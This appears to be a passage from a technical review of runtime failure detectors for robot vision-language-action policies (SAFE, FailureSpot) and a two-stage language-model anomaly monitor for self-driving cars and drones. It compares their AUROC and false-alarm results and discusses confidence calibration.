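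The simulation averages for the top two rows cover fewer tests because those scores don't work with every VLA. Gu and colleagues also adapted the flow and nearest-neighbour scores to learn from failures.

An AUROC of 0.64 is too low for most practical uses. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of failures would also stop 63% of successful runs. At an AUROC of 0.87, it would stop 23%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were so varied that their failures had little in common.

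Conformal thresholds didn't solve this problem. Gu and colleagues calibrated them on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, so the calibration and test runs weren't exchangeable. SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks.

In the simulated LIBERO benchmark, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue until time is up. A detector that only counted seconds would therefore appear perfect. SAFE's summed score can only rise, so the difference in length would have inflated its results too. Gu and colleagues prevented this by comparing all runs of a task at the same length.

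SAFE often raised the alarm before a person watching the recording would have stepped in. In one simulated test, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. This could be useful, but the detector may have detected a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake in progress.

### Labelling the moment of failure

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did everything right until it dropped a pot halfway through. Ma and colleagues tried to correct this in FailureSpot. They watched the recordings and marked when each run went wrong and, if the robot recovered, when it did so. The training has three steps:

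1. Compute a rough failure score for each step from the inconsistency and size of the robot's actions, and train a small network to predict it from the VLA's features.
2. Select the runs for which this network is most uncertain, measured by the average entropy of its predictions.
3. Train the network further on human labels for the selected runs.

The rough score alone predicts failure poorly. Larger movements normally raise it, so a frozen robot gets a low failure score. With $\pi_0$, a detector trained only on this score had an AUROC between 0.30 and 0.42, worse than chance. It became useful only after correction with human labels.

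Ma and colleagues tested FailureSpot on ten simulated LIBERO tasks, with 500 runs for each of three VLAs. They trained the detectors on three tasks and tested them on the other seven. Humans labeled 15% of the available runs, which is between 13 and 23 runs, depending on which of the paper's two descriptions of the 15% is used. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs on those seven tasks. ActProbe, another 2026 detector, uses the consistency and size of the actions.

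| Detector | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of consecutive chunks | 0.642 | 0.733 | – |
| Flow score | 0.673 | 0.811 | 0.548 |
| ActProbe | 0.695 | – | 0.585 |
| SAFE, summed score | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.545 |
| FailureSpot, simple network | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.503 |
| FailureSpot, LSTM | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.561 |

FailureSpot clearly leads for $\pi_0$, but for $\pi_0$-FAST it is barely ahead of the flow score. For OpenVLA, every detector is close to chance. SAFE scored 0.73 with OpenVLA in its original test, where it was trained on seven of the ten tasks instead of three. A detector may therefore need training on many tasks before it works on new ones, but SAFE's lower score could also be because Ma and colleagues had less reason to tune it than its developers did.

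FailureSpot did better at classifying individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.905 for $\pi_0$ on the new tasks. Part of this may come from timing, because every step after a run has permanently failed counts as a failure, so a detector could do better than chance by giving later steps higher scores. At FailureSpot's most accurate threshold, the average alarm came slightly before the average moment of failure, but that average can include both premature and late alarms. Ma and colleagues didn't test the detector on a real robot or use its alarms to prevent failures.

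### Traffic lights on a truck

A self-driving car may make a dangerous mistake about what a scene means even if its perception network recognises every object correctly. For example, a truck carrying unlit traffic lights contains only familiar objects, but the car may brake for the lights even though they aren't controlling traffic. A stop sign pictured on a billboard can cause the same kind of mistake. Both examples come from documented failures.

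Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, proposed a monitor with a fast stage and a slow stage. It works as follows:

1. An object detector lists what the camera sees, for example "a traffic light on a truck".
2. A language model turns this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
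3. The monitor compares the embedding with stored ones from ordinary operation. In the simplest version, the score depends on the closest match.
4. If the scene is less familiar than 95% of the stored ones, the monitor sends the description to a larger language model.
5. The larger model reasons about the scene and chooses whether to continue or to use one of several fallback plans, such as landing elsewhere.

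The larger model may take seconds to answer, so the controller keeps the fallback plans feasible in the meantime. It computes a route to each safe area and requires all the routes to start with the same movements until the answer is due. This usually makes the vehicle slow down. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues proved that the vehicle will reach the chosen area within a fixed time, provided the answer arrives by the deadline and the vehicle moves exactly as the controller's motion model predicts.

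The CARLA test of the fast stage used scenes based on real failures of self-driving cars. Every anomaly in these scenes required the car to respond.

| Monitor | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | Object list | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet embeddings | Object list | 69% | 5% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | Object list | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, with step-by-step reasoning | Image | 89% | 10% |
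| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, unfamiliar routes | Image | 99% | 57% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Image | 40% | 13% |

Comparing scene descriptions with past experience worked better than asking GPT-4 whether a scene was unusual, at least when Mistral embedded the descriptions. But the comparison was uneven because the two embedding models received error-free object lists from the simulator, while GPT-4's lists came from an object detector that sometimes misdescribed ordinary scenes. On a real car, a detector could miss an object, and the embedding would then not reflect it. The image-based CLIP monitor doesn't need an object list, but on unfamiliar routes it raised false alarms on more than half of the ordinary scenes because it also responded to harmless differences in appearance.

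Mistral was the most accurate model but was too slow for the drone. It took 0.32 seconds on the onboard computer, compared with 0.028 seconds for MPNet. The drone therefore ran MPNet, which had missed 31% of the anomalies in CARLA.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues tested the slow stage on written descriptions of unusual scenes around an air taxi, some dangerous and some harmless. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. The much smaller Llama 2 chose one in 52% and 46%, which is little better than chance. The slow stage can only cancel alarms, so it also lowers the detection rate. If the fast stage catches 95% of dangerous scenes and the slow stage confirms 89% of those, the whole monitor catches 85%.

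In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the safe area the language model chose, compared with 23% of the time for a planner that ignored the model's response time. This result shows that the planner works, but it doesn't show whether the language model chose correctly. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but in the hardware tests GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At a constant 2.5 metres per second, the drone travels 3.8 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 18.9 seconds.

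A real drone then landed normally amid clutter, diverted when another drone occupied its landing site, and carried on after the monitor flagged a harmless keyboard on the ground. These were demonstrations with no measured success rate. Much stronger language models have appeared since 2024, so the error rates and delays above probably don't apply to today's best models.

Robot arms can use the same division of work. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes FIDeL, in which a detector with a conformal threshold flags unusual images and a vision-language model discards the harmless ones. This is one way to act only on uncertainty that matters to the task, but the vision-language model could mistakenly discard a correct alarm.

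### Is the language model's confidence calibrated?

The 2024 experiments don't answer this question. The language model chose an action without giving a probability, and Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues reported its detection and false alarm rates but didn't report a calibration error. In 2026, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues still listed calibration under unfamiliar conditions as a key technical challenge.

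An accuracy of 90% doesn't mean that each answer deserves a confidence of 0.9. Suppose one in ten anomalies that reach GPT-4 is dangerous. With the rates from the air taxi test, the probability of danger after each answer is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.89}{0.1\times 0.89+0.9\times 0.10} = 50\% \text{ after "fall back"}, \qquad \frac{0.1\times 0.11}{0.1\times 0.11+0.9\times 0.90} = 1.3\% \text{ after "continue"}.$$

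If half of the anomalies were dangerous, these figures would be 90% and 11%. Engineers therefore need to know what fraction of the anomalies their own vehicle encounters are dangerous before they can turn an answer into a calibrated confidence.

Conformal prediction can use a language model's confidence without assuming that it is calibrated. Xu and colleagues describe how Ren and colleagues applied the method to a language model that plans a robot's actions. If the prediction set leaves the choice of action unclear, the robot asks a person for help.

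Exchangeable calibration data is hard to collect for rare anomalies. As in the uncertainty wrapper example, engineers would need about 300 independent cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of "continue" answers are wrong. Even then, the result would apply only to similar anomalies, but the slow stage exists mainly for scenes nobody has recorded before.
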